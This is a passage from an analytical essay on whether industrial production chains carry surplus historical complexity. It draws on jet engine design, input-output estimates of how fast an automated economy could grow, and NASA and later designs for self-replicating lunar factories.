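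Whittle's engine compressed air with a single spinning wheel that flung the air outward. Most later designers of large engines chose axial compressors, in which the air flows straight back through alternating rows of spinning blades and fixed vanes. These engines are narrower for the same airflow and so have less drag. But each stage (one row of blades and one of vanes) compresses the air only a little. Ball's *Advanced Technologies Impact on Compressor Design and Development* (1989) reports that the first turbojet with an axial compressor, the German Jumo 004, needed eight stages to reach a pressure ratio of 3.

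The GE9X's main compressor raises the pressure 27-fold in eleven stages. The Jumo's compressor needed eight stages to triple the pressure, so stages that weak would have to number 24 to reach 27. Better blade shapes have therefore eliminated more than half of the stages. Engineers were removing parts as well as adding them, which Arthur's account of structural deepening mostly leaves out.

### Vanes that turn

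A compressor blade is a small wing, and like any wing it stalls if the air meets it too steeply. Designers shape the blades for full speed. At lower speeds, the air reaching the back of the compressor is less dense than at full speed and doesn't all fit through the narrow passages there. This slows the air entering the front, so the front blades stall, and in a bad case the flow reverses.

General Electric's J79, a fighter engine of the 1950s, avoided this with vanes that pivot to keep the air at a good angle. The military had asked for a "mechanically-simple" engine, and according to DVIDS's *Tinker Celebrates 75 Years*, the pivoting vanes reduced both stalls and weight. The vanes needed levers and actuators, but these weighed less than the obvious alternative, which was to split the compressor between two shafts so that the front and back could turn at different speeds. Pratt & Whitney's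 J57 used that design. The J57 had 16 stages and the J79 had 17, and both reached pressure ratios of about 12 or 13.

Two companies got past the same limit in different ways and ended up with compressors of about the same length. This is good evidence that historical accident explains the form of industry but not its amount of complexity. It also suggests a new design would still need something to prevent stalls. The GE9X has both two shafts and pivoting vanes because its pressure ratio is much higher.

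### Cooling the blades

Turbine blades sit in the hot gas behind the burner, and hotter gas does more work. According to *Advanced Cooling in Gas Turbines 2016 Max Jakob Memorial Award Paper* (2018), the gas in advanced turbines is about 1,700°C, while the blade material starts to yield at about 1,200°C. The blades survive because they are hollow and 3 to 5% of the compressor's air, at about 700°C, flows through them and cools them.

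The benefit is easy to estimate for an ideal engine. The useful work from each kilogram of air is the work the turbine extracts minus the work the compressor uses, which is proportional to

*T*(hot) × (1 − 1/*x*) − *T*(intake) × (*x* − 1)

Here *x* is the pressure ratio raised to the power 0.286, or about 3.2 for a ratio of 60, and temperatures are in kelvins. With intake air at 15°C, the result is about 376 for gas at 1,200°C and 721 for gas at 1,700°C. Cooling nearly doubles the work from each kilogram of air and uses at most a twentieth of the air. Without cooling, an engine would need a core almost twice as large to produce the same power.

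Further additions followed, much as Arthur describes. Dust can block the narrow passages in the blades, so the GE9X has a separator that removes dust from the cooling air, according to Power Progress' *General Electric starts series production of GE9X*. Bergholz's *Intelligent Engine Systems* describes GE engineers' work for NASA on ways to cool the cooling air and control its flow.

A better blade material could make the cooling passages, the dust separator and the controls unnecessary. Ball notes that Whittle's 1930 patent already mentioned ceramic turbine blades. The GE9X has five kinds of component made from a ceramic composite, according to GE Aerospace's *Test Early, Test Often*, and they need less than half as much cooling air as metal ones. None of the five is a spinning blade, which has to withstand much larger forces. Until somebody learns to make reliable uncooled blades, the parts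 needed for cooling count toward the knowledge ratio.

The composite also has its own supply chain. GE had to build plants to make silicon carbide fiber and turn it into tape before it could mold any parts, so some of the complexity removed from the engine would reappear in those plants.

### What a fresh design would leave out

A designer who had to match the thrust, fuel use and safety of a modern engine would keep nearly everything described so far, as well as the fire detectors and de-icing equipment on Arthur's list. These add no thrust, but the engine couldn't meet the same safety requirements without them.

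Parts that exist only to compensate for an earlier choice are easier to find where the engine meets the aircraft. Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s to sit close to the ground. The engines of the latest version, the 737 MAX, have larger fans, so Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. This changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. After false readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors.

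That is the kind of structural deepening the accumulation view predicts. A new aircraft with longer landing gear could have carried the engines in the usual place and would probably have needed none of these additions. The additions did terrible damage but hardly lengthened the production chain, because the patch was mostly software and the sensors were already there.

The engines offer a more direct test because companies sometimes design them nearly from scratch. An airline buying an Airbus A320neo can choose between two engines with similar thrust and fuel use. The LEAP, from a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, has 23 stages, counting the fan, compressors and turbines. Pratt & Whitney's engine has 17. Its gearbox lets the fan turn slowly while the turbine driving it turns fast, and a fast turbine needs fewer stages.

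The LEAP has about 1.35 times as many stages as Pratt & Whitney's engine. Pratt & Whitney's gearbox offsets part of that saving, because it adds gears, bearings and an oil system that the LEAP doesn't need. It also took about twenty years to develop. The LEAP's designers were free to depart from older engines, but they preferred the design with more stages because they knew how to make it reliable, and Pratt & Whitney's engines have spent more time out of service. The difference looks more like a reasonable disagreement than a historical leftover, though each company's opinion was partly shaped by the engines it had built before.

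### Fewer parts by redesign

Engines have sometimes become much simpler from one generation to the next. Mann (2000), in *Trimming Evolution Patterns For Complex Systems*, compares a 1970s fighter engine with a newer one. The old engine had three shafts, twelve compressor stages and over a thousand separate compressor blades. The newer one performs better with two shafts, eight stages and fewer than half as many components. Mann doesn't name them, but the descriptions fit the engines of the Tornado and its successor, the Eurofighter.

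Mann concludes that the number of parts in jet engines peaked around the 1970s. That may be true of the spinning parts of fighter engines, but the GE9X's 35,370 parts are hard to reconcile with a general decline. Even the GE9X has fewer of some parts than its predecessor, such as fan blades (16, down from 22).

The newer fighter engine owes much of its simplicity to the blisk, a disk and its blades made as one piece. Older disks have a slot for each blade. Aircraft Commerce notes that blisks are lighter and improve the airflow because they have no joints. They became practical for this use only when engineers could machine the curved blades accurately from solid metal and predict how they would vibrate. The older engine had surplus parts because engineers in 1970 did not yet know how to do without the slots. As with ibuprofen, the history ratio rose when the better design arrived, reaching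 more than 2 for any factory still building the old engine.

Blisks are harder to repair, however. When a stone damages a separate blade, a mechanic can slide it out and put in another. Rolls-Royce says blisks are difficult to replace, and it worked with universities on using lasers and computer models to rebuild the damaged areas. If Lee is right that robots will struggle with repairs, an industry run by machines might use the engine with a thousand separate blades instead.

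### Fewer parts by printing

Another way to merge parts is additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. A laser melts a thin layer of metal powder in the shape of one slice of the part. The machine spreads more powder on top and repeats this thousands of times. The process can make internal channels that no cutting tool could reach, so one printed part can replace several that workers used to make separately and join.

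| Printed component | Parts before | Parts after |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel nozzle tip for the LEAP (GE) | About 20 | 1 |
| Printed sections of the Catalyst turboprop (GE) | 855 | 12 |
| Test injector for a rocket engine (NASA, 2013) | 115 | 2 |

These figures come from the organizations that made the components, which naturally publicize their best cases. The savings are also proportionally smaller for a whole engine. A LEAP has 18 or 19 fuel nozzles, so printing their tips removes about 350 parts, or less than 2% if the engine has 20,000. GE prints about 300 of the GE9X's parts, and the engine still has over 35,000 in total.

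SpaceX has gone further with its Raptor rocket engine by building many of the pipes and cooling channels into the metal. The company publishes the engine's weight but not its part count. The first version weighed 2,080 kilograms and produced 185 tons of thrust, and the third weighs 1,525 kilograms and produces 280 tons. Mechanics may have to cut the engine open to reach parts that used to be on the outside.

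Printing reduces the number of parts more readily than the number of kinds of operation. A printed nozzle takes nine operations: melting the alloy and spraying it into powder, sieving the powder, printing the part, removing the loose powder, relieving stresses in a furnace, cutting the part off its base, squeezing it under hot gas to close pores, machining the surfaces that have to fit, and scanning the inside for cracks. An older nozzle needed about seven: casting, rolling bar stock, machining, brazing, welding, heat treatment and inspection. The old factory repeated several of them for each of the twenty pieces, so printing reduces the total work. But the industrial base has slightly more kinds of process, and it has to supply lasers, fast mirrors and very clean gas for the printers.

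The powder also has to be nearly perfect. In 2023, Pratt & Whitney's parent company disclosed that contaminated powder had gone into disks for the A320neo engine, and airlines had to ground hundreds of aircraft for inspections and repairs. Those disks were forged from powder rather than printed, but printed parts can have the same kind of hidden flaw. New kinds of parts also need a lot of testing. The GE9X has run more than 30,000 test cycles, which GE Aerospace says helped validate its ceramic and printed parts.

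For a small industrial base, the best argument for printing is that a printer needs only a new file for each shape, where a foundry needs a new mold. This advantage has little to do with part counts. A factory that makes a few copies each of ten thousand different spare parts could do without thousands of molds.

### How far Arthur supports the accumulation view

Arthur is right that engines grow as engineers add subsystems, and that many of these serve only other subsystems. That alone doesn't support the accumulation view, because someone designing the whole engine today would include from the start most of the compressor stages, vanes and cooled blades that engineers added one at a time.

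Arthur comes close to conceding this in his 1993 essay. He writes that added complexity makes for an efficient machine if something weeds out useless functions, and otherwise "merely encumbers." His jet engines are an example of the first case, and his examples of the second are mostly bureaucracies. Airlines spend a large share of their money on fuel, and every useless kilogram makes a plane burn more of it, so engine makers have unusually strong reasons to remove dead weight. Industries whose products don't fly may be less thorough about removing useless parts.

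The switch from pistons to jets also shows that the simplicity of a new principle can be temporary. Whittle started afresh and built an engine with only a few hundred parts, but it produced little thrust and wasted fuel. The number of parts rose again as customers demanded more thrust and lower fuel bills. If the old complexity had been mainly left over from past decisions, more of the reduction should have lasted.

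For a newly designed engine, then, the history ratio is probably close to 1. Relaxing the engine's requirements saves many more parts. Manufacturers still sell engines with one compressor wheel and one turbine wheel, essentially Whittle's layout, for model aircraft and small drones. Their owners care more about price than fuel use, and the engines don't have to carry passengers across an ocean for fourteen hours.

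## American production methods from 1947 to 2017 compared

Prices influence how factories make things, and AI would change the price of labor more than any other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. His estimate is higher if factories can return to some methods that American industry used decades ago. The calculation measures how much equipment and material each product takes, not the number of steps in making it, so the higher estimate doesn't show that industry has grown needlessly complicated.

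### Input-output tables and self-reproduction

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest set covers 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

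Here is the whole record for an imaginary economy with two industries, which make steel and machines:

| | Per ton of steel a year | Per machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0 | 2 tons |
| Machines needed | ¼ | ½ |

The first row is the input-output table and the second is the companion table. Suppose the economy has 100 machines, half in a steel mill and half in a workshop. The mill makes 200 tons of steel a year, exactly what the workshop needs to make 100 new machines. If a tenth of the old machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.9 per year. Any other split of the machines would produce either too little steel for the workshop or more than it could use.

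This is the economy's maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it. New machines go to work as soon as they are finished, so the economy doubles in 0.69/0.9 years, or about nine months. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

With hundreds of industries, the principle is the same. Nobody consumes anything, every industry grows at the same rate, and this has to hold for each good:

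output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock

In matrix form, *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*. Here *x* lists the outputs, and *A*, *D* and *B* give the inputs, replacements and capital that each industry needs per unit of output. Only one growth rate *g* allows every industry to have a positive output.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), applies this to 398 American industries. If labor were free and plants ran as they do today, the rate would be 0.61 per year. Running the plants around the clock, with breaks for maintenance, raises it to 0.85. Paying for the robots and computers that replace the workers lowers it only to 0.79, assuming a robot body costs $30,000. The fastest-growing economy also has a very different makeup from today's, with machinery accounting for 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% now.

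### Choosing methods from five different years

Those figures assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, which firms chose when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder estimates that robots and computers could do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage. But tying up capital would cost more, because a machine doing one job could otherwise be helping to make more machines. Methods that use a lot of labor and little equipment might then be worth reviving.

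In the two-industry economy, suppose that an older kind of mill makes twelve tons of steel a year per machine instead of four, because workers do much of the job by hand. Suppose also that robots can do the handwork, with one robot for each machine, and that a robot takes as much to build as a machine. The economy can put 20 machines and 20 robots in the mill, which makes 240 tons of steel, and the other 60 machines in the workshop, which turns the steel into 120 new machines or robots. After subtracting the tenth that wears out, the growth rate is 1.1 instead of 0.9. The older mill gives faster growth as long as it needs fewer than two robots per machine.

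Binder had a computer make choices like this for the real economy, using American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Tables from 1967, 1977 and 1997 made almost no difference. The economist Han had earlier used a similar technique to combine methods from pairs of national tables, choosing one of the two in each of 36 sectors.

Most goods have changed too much since 1947 for this sort of comparison. Of the 398 industries, Binder found 97 with products he could compare to those of at least one earlier year, and he sorted them into three tiers by how much he trusted the comparison. The first tier contains goods measured in physical units such as tons or kilowatt-hours. Goods in the second are also measured in physical units but have changed somewhat. For the third, he had to compare the inflation-adjusted value of shipments, mostly between 1987 and 2017.

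The computer can't take only the best parts of an old method. If it selects a 1972 aluminum smelter, it must also use everything the smelter bought, including 1972 construction and law firms. Binder describes each year as an island that can trade comparable goods with the others but has to supply its own construction and business services. Only the 2017 island can build robots and computers, which it ships to the others.

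These are the main results, with plants running around the clock and with the construction delays that Binder expects of automated builders:

| Methods available | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods, without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus older methods for first-tier goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
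| Older methods for all three tiers, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 per year. The computer selected heavy industrial goods mostly from the oldest tables and most machinery from 1987. The 27% increase from 0.88 to 1.12 is the most trustworthy part of the case for older methods.

The self-reproduction rate of the whole American economy has more than halved since 1947. Binder attributes this to firms replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. The comparison treats labor as free, so it makes the methods of 1947 look better than they were. Richer deposits may also have helped the older economy, and returning to its methods would not bring them back. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900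 to 0.5% today, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and poorer ore takes more equipment per ton of metal.

### Offices, driver's cabs and locker rooms

Removing what exists only for human workers raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, nearly as large an increase as the first-tier goods provide. Binder went through the tables row by row to decide what an automated firm could do without. He removed office buildings and the lunches that a mining company buys for its workers, but kept most of the cost of warehouses. He assumed a saving of 10% on vehicles with driver's cabs and on factory buildings with bathrooms, locker rooms and parking. His figure for accounting and legal services is a rough guess, because an automated firm has no payroll but still has to audit its books and decide where to invest. Offices were the largest saving, whether firms own or rent them.

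Hardly any of this is left over from history. A company building on an empty site today would still include the bathrooms and cabs, because it would employ people. They add nothing to the history ratio. They would become leftovers only once robots did the work, because old plants would still have locker rooms that a new plant would omit. The history ratio would then rise, as it did for ibuprofen when a shorter route appeared.

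The same goes for less visible features of factories. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. The grip on a tool is useful for now, but a robot arm doesn't need a grip or a trigger because the tool can be bolted to the arm.

Real leftovers are more likely in the gap between average and leading plants. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the full spread between good and bad plants by managing them all well and replacing old equipment with the best available. Some weaker plants presumably have layouts and machines that nobody would choose today. Others are badly run or poorly located, and the productivity figures don't separate these causes. Whatever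 the cause, closing the gap speeds up growth only modestly.

Shorter-lived equipment should be grouped with the change in prices. At a real interest rate of about 5%, it makes sense to build a machine that lasts thirty years. But if the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in that time, so the machine hardly matters for nearly all of its working life. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner is then the better choice. How much cheaper is uncertain, because Binder took the limits for each type of equipment from estimates by the AI model Claude, which were not based on measurements.

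### Why faster growth doesn't mean fewer steps

The growth rate of the two-industry economy is the same whether its steel mill has five operations or fifty, as long as the mill needs the same number of machines per ton. Replacing workers with machinery can even shorten a process. If one expensive machine does in a single pass what ten workers did with hand tools, the older method has less equipment but more steps. Binder's results are compatible with old methods being simpler than new ones, equally complex, or more complex.

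An economy that mixes methods from different years probably needs more kinds of process in total than today's does. It might run 1947 steel mills beside 2017 chip factories, and each island would have its own construction industry. Someone who wanted the smallest possible industrial base would avoid using several generations of methods at once, even if that meant slower growth.

A 1947 steel mill is obviously simple in one respect, because it contains no computer chips. But in an automated economy its workers would be robots, which contain many chips, so the complexity would move from the mill's equipment to its workforce.

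Input-output tables can also provide a direct, though crude, measure of how long production chains are. In Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, a product's number of stages is

stages = 1 + the sum, over all inputs, of (the input's share of the product's value × the input's own stages)

If a steel mill buys nothing from other plants, steel has one production stage. If steel makes up 40% of a machine's value and the machine's maker buys nothing else, the machine has 1 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.4 stages. Fally found that the average for the American economy is below 2 and fell by more than 10% between 1947 and 2002. A growing share of services explains part of the decline, but the average also fell for physical goods alone.

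This counts somewhat against the accumulation view, since chains that keep adding layers should get longer. But each plant counts as one stage, so a factory could add a hundred operations without changing the count. Adding a supplier whose product is cheap barely changes the count, and ten suppliers working in parallel count the same as one that charges as much as all ten combined. Fally also found that stages increased most for complex goods, where one would most expect workarounds to accumulate.

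Gorry (2024), in *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, reports that service industries now supply a larger share of both inputs and investment than in 1947, and goods industries a smaller one. Purchases of services can rise without adding layers to production. If a factory dismisses its own accountants and hires an accounting firm, the table shows a new purchase although the work is the same. The added consultants and software licenses therefore may not be the extra layers that a supporter of the accumulation view might take them for.

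### How much prices matter

Binder's study does support a claim about the aim of production. Firms chose today's methods to suit expensive labor and cheap capital, and firms facing the opposite prices would choose some different ones. A large aim ratio would have a similar cause, although that ratio counts steps. The study also suggests that firms weren't locked in to their old methods. American firms gave up the labor-intensive methods of 1947 as wages rose, much as chemical companies gave up acetylene when ethylene became cheap.

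Some economists doubt that prices have much influence on the choice of methods. *Best techniques leave little room for substitution* (Kersting and Schefold, 2021) considers an economy that can take each industry's method from any of several countries. With 30 countries and 31 industries, there are 30³¹ possible combinations, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. An earlier study had found that only 63 of them are ever the best choice, however income is divided between wages and profits. Kersting and Schefold proved that the number should be small if good and bad combinations are scattered at random. Their formula, two-thirds of the natural logarithm of the number of combinations, gives about 70 here. They conclude that ordinary changes in wages or interest rates have little effect on major technologies, which change mainly because of technical progress.

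Binder's own results partly support this. Tables from other rich countries added little once he had the older American ones. He thinks tables from poorer countries with more labor-intensive industries might add more, but he couldn't find any with enough detail.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an automated economy is far outside the ordinary range of wages. Going from one of the 63 best combinations to the next normally changes the method in one industry. That makes 62 changes among 31 industries, so the average industry switches method twice between the extremes of zero profits and zero wages. Wages in Binder's economy are close to zero. In the simplest version of Kersting and Schefold's model, the switches also cluster near the two extremes, although Kersting and Schefold saw no clear sign of this in the data from the 30 countries.

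The finding that old methods made better use of capital is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that, on any given task, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. Over seventy years, that is about an eightfold gain for machines relative to workers. A modern machine may be much better at its task than the 1947 version, but a modern factory may use machines for so many more tasks that it needs more equipment overall.

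An automated economy might therefore do best with modern machines for some tasks and handwork by robots for the rest. Binder's calculation can't include that combination, because it adopts each old method whole, so his figures may understate the effect of different prices. He also let the 2017 industries replace equipment with labor directly, using economists' estimates of how easily they can do so. Half of the industries then cut their equipment per unit of output by more than half. However, those estimates come from small changes in wages and may not hold for a drop of 92%.

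### Objections to the comparison

Binder's first tier compares steel from 1947 and 2017 by the ton, with no allowance for better quality. If modern steel is stronger or more uniform, the calculation makes the old mill look better than it was. Old mills and power plants also had little equipment for cleaning their smoke. That equipment ties up capital without producing any steel, so an economy that went back to the old methods would save money partly by polluting more, and would have to add the equipment again if it wanted clean air.

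The data are also less detailed than the count of 398 industries suggests. The government reports capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries, and Binder gives each detailed industry the figure for its broad industry. The main 1947 table has 192 industries, and the mix of buildings and equipment in its capital figures comes from 1963. Broad categories can hide differences between methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds an American growth rate of 0.54 instead of 0.61 when it uses international tables with 45 sectors, and the series attributes the difference to averaging fast and slow industries together.

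A related problem, raised by Kersting and Schefold, is that some methods depend on local geography or slow-changing institutions, so another country can't simply adopt them. Methods from another decade may be no easier to transfer, since many of the people who knew how to run a 1947 mill are dead, and much of what they knew was tacit knowledge of the kind Lee thinks chip factories depend on.

The older methods also depend on the modern economy for their workers, since the 1947 mill would stand idle without robots and chips from the 2017 island. The study therefore doesn't show that a simpler, older industry could keep itself going without people. It also assumes that robots can do all the manual work that people did in 1947, which is the ability Lee doubts most. If robots cost ten times as much as Binder assumes and their work takes ten times as much computing, the growth rate with 2017 methods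 falls from 0.79 to 0.46, even before counting construction delays. The loss would be greater for methods that need more workers, and many of the old mills would no longer be worth reviving.

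## Self-replicating factories designed from a blank sheet

Binder's old steel mills depend on modern robots and chips, so his calculation doesn't show how small an industry could be and still supply itself. Space engineers have worked on nearly the same question for about fifty years. Launching a factory to the Moon is expensive, so they have looked for the smallest set of machines that could land there, dig up soil and build copies of themselves. They had no old plants to accommodate. If historical layers explain much of the length of today's production chains, these designs should be far simpler than industry on Earth.

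### What closure measures

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a manufacturing system can make for itself. Space engineers usually measure it by mass, because launch costs depend on mass. For an industrial base, the number of different types of part matters more, and the two measures can be far apart. Take an imaginary 100-ton factory with 1,000 types of part:

| | Types of part | Total mass |
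|---|---|---|
| Made on site (beams, plates, pipes, casings) | 200 | 95 tons |
| Imported (chips, sensors, bearings, seals) | 800 | 5 tons |

The factory can make 95% of its own parts by mass, but only 20% of the types of part. That may be good enough for a space agency, which can send up 5 tons of small parts for each new factory. AI systems on an Earth without people would have to make the other 800 types, along with the machines that produce them, which could include most of the machines in today's chip industry.

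A factory also needs information closure, meaning that it can store its own designs and control its own work. If people on Earth steer the robots, the factory still depends on those people even if it makes all its own parts.

Filling one gap can open others. A factory that starts making its own bearings needs a grinding machine, which contains parts that the factory may not be able to make. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the condition for this to end: each part must require, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. If each type of part requires *r* new types, and each of those requires *r* more, then

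total types = starting types / (1 − *r*)

Starting from 1,000 types, the total is 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, 10,000 if it is 0.9 and 100,000 if it is 0.99. Nobody has measured *r*. The list is finite, since the world's industry as a whole makes all its own machines. But NASA concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

### NASA's 100-ton seed

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara spent ten weeks on a NASA study of automation in space. Part of the team designed a lunar factory that would start as a "seed" of about 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. These are the masses the team estimated:

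| Part of the seed | Mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar cells and their supports | 22 |
| Workshops for making parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly and repair robots | 4.1–5.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Warehouse, vehicles and radio beacons | 3 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

Paving robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs for the factory's floor. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to the chemical plant, which would extract metals and other materials. The workshops would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would power everything.

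After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components every working year. The team didn't derive this replication time. It picked one year as a trial value and then checked that the masses were consistent with it. If every seed built its own copy, there would be 512 after ten working years. If all the seeds worked together on each new one, there would be 12,367, because new machines would start work sooner. (A working year takes two calendar years in this plan, presumably because the factory stops during the two-week lunar night.)

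The NASA team wanted full closure, with nothing shipped in after the seed landed. Earlier designs for space factories, which weren't meant to copy themselves, had reached 90 to 96% closure by mass. Their designers called the remaining 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", and the usual examples were chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team thought importing such parts might still be cheaper than making them.

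Storing the factory's designs and maps would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was an enormous amount in 1980, but a cheap phone can hold it today. Information closure is therefore the part of the plan that has held up best, although an AI able to run the factory would need far more computing power than the team allowed for.

### Eighteen elements instead of 84

American industry used 84 chemical elements at the time, many of them very rare on the Moon. The amount of soil that the factory must process to get one element, per kilogram of new factory, is

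soil needed = element's share of the factory / (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

If the machines were 1% copper, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of lunar soil for every kilogram of machinery. The soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that the plant could recover 93% of any element. Aluminum makes up 6.8% of the soil, so the same mass of aluminum would take only 0.16 kilograms of soil. The wires in NASA's design are therefore aluminum, with insulation spun from molten basalt.

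The same soil can yield many elements in turn, so the total depends on whichever element is hardest to get. Freitas and Zachary (1981), two of the people behind the design, compared three sets of elements:

| Materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| All those in American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simplified mix based on American consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
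| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil are enough for more than 90% closure by mass. Most of the digging is for the last few percent. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, a factory that needed all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

The team listed the elements that the machines and electronics needed, then added the chemicals for extracting them. It checked whether the factory could make those chemicals and repeated the process until the list stopped growing. The final list has 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 process chemicals.

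The team chose a less efficient way to make nitric acid so that the factory would not have to mine and refine platinum. Chemical companies make the acid by reacting ammonia with oxygen over platinum, which is too rare on the Moon. The lunar factory would instead pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which converts at most 2.5% of the gas and wastes a great deal of electricity. Likewise, iron oxide or powdered ceramic would replace the usual platinum or vanadium catalyst in making sulfuric acid.

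The factory has to make every chemical it needs, and enough of each in time. Hydrogen is the tightest constraint. The plant could extract about 200 kilograms a year, and water, ammonia and the various acids would take 190, leaving 10 for leaks. Even this budget assumes 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, slightly less than the 45 that Freitas and Zachary calculated for full closure.

The plant is also more complex than the list of materials suggests. NASA divided it into 13 units, but the unit that dissolves soil in hydrofluoric acid contains 34 pieces of equipment, such as tanks and centrifuges, and 111 pipe connections that each need at least one valve.

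### Four ways to make a million parts

In another appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the team estimated that industry uses about 300 distinct techniques for making parts, and chose four for the seed:

- casting metal in plaster molds
- cutting and welding with lasers
- condensing metal vapor into thin sheets
- drawing molten basalt into fibers

The main machine would be a robot that presses patterns into wet plaster or carves it with hand tools. The team assumed that an average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, so the seed would have about a million parts. It also assumed about a thousand copies of each type of part, which gives about a thousand types. The robot would have to finish a mold about every thirty seconds, all year.

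Comparing 300 techniques with four makes the design look simpler than it is. NASA's flowchart of the workshop also has ball mills, magnetic separators, kilns, furnaces and a machine that wraps wire, and the four techniques leave out electronics. The chip plant weighs 3 tons in the study's summary of masses and 7 tons in the appendix, and neither figure is consistent with the lower estimate of 0.1 tons for all the workshops. One of ASML's latest lithography machines weighs 150 tons, more than the whole seed. The chips of 1980 were much simpler, but they couldn't run a modern AI.

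The thousand types of part are also a guess. To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, somebody would have to list them, which the team estimated would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team argued instead that machines mostly consist of familiar things like bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and that four techniques could make all of these. That is reasonable for a bracket but much less convincing for a ball bearing, because plaster casting is accurate only to about a tenth of a millimeter and a laser would have to finish the part. NASA made a good case for closure of materials but left closure of parts unproven.

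The team thought the necessary automation could arrive within ten to twenty years with funding. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, proposed building up to the full factory in four stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then make other products too, then make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. Forty years later, engineers had barely got past the first stage. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes existing self-replicating machines as collections of ready-made modules, and *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) confirms that nobody had built a self-replicating factory.

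### Later designs and the parts they import

Borgue and Hein chose an easier target than NASA's. Their probe would weigh less than 100 kilograms and use material from asteroids to replicate about 70% of its mass. The smallest suitable metal printers weigh less than 20 kilograms, but printers for solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100, which is more than the entire probe. The first probe would therefore carry chips for its descendants.

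Even partial closure can save a lot of launch mass. Twelve ordinary probes of 100 kilograms weigh 1,200 kilograms, while one replicating probe weighs 430 kilograms when it carries the 30% of eleven copies that it can't make itself. Borgue and Hein expect replication to be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. But little of the saving comes from a shorter supply chain, because ordinary factories on Earth still make the chips.

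*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a factory that would reach full closure gradually. People would land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it by remote control at first. Early machines couldn't make everything they needed, but each generation would make more. The result would be 156 tons of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. If people landed 41 tons to speed up manufacturing, the result could be as much as 40,000 tons with up to 100,000 robots. Shipments from Earth would amount to 8% of the final mass in the small version and 0.1% in the large one.

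This plan complicates the accumulation view because its designers, though free of industrial history, chose to start with crude machines and add better ones in layers. An industry may therefore look layered because simple tools have to come before complicated ones, even if nothing in it is an accident. The layers would be surplus only if the crude machines stayed in use after the better ones had made them unnecessary.

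Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has tried hardest to reduce the number of materials. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery insists that a true self-replicator has to make both its parts and the tools for making them. *Lunar Demandite* goes through the functions of a spacecraft and looks for a lunar material that can perform each one. It concludes that, with some provisos, lunar minerals can supply materials for all of them. Adding minerals that contain potassium, rare earths and phosphorus would improve the machines' performance but give them few new abilities.

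*Sustainable ISRU on the Moon* (Ellery, 2020) relies heavily on one process for making metals. An electric current removes the oxygen from a metal oxide in molten salt, leaving very pure metal without the use of toxic chemicals. The process works for many metals, so one kind of equipment can replace several, although other chemistry has to prepare the oxides. The plan also depends on printing electric motors and electronics. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* presents this as a prospect rather than an existing capability.

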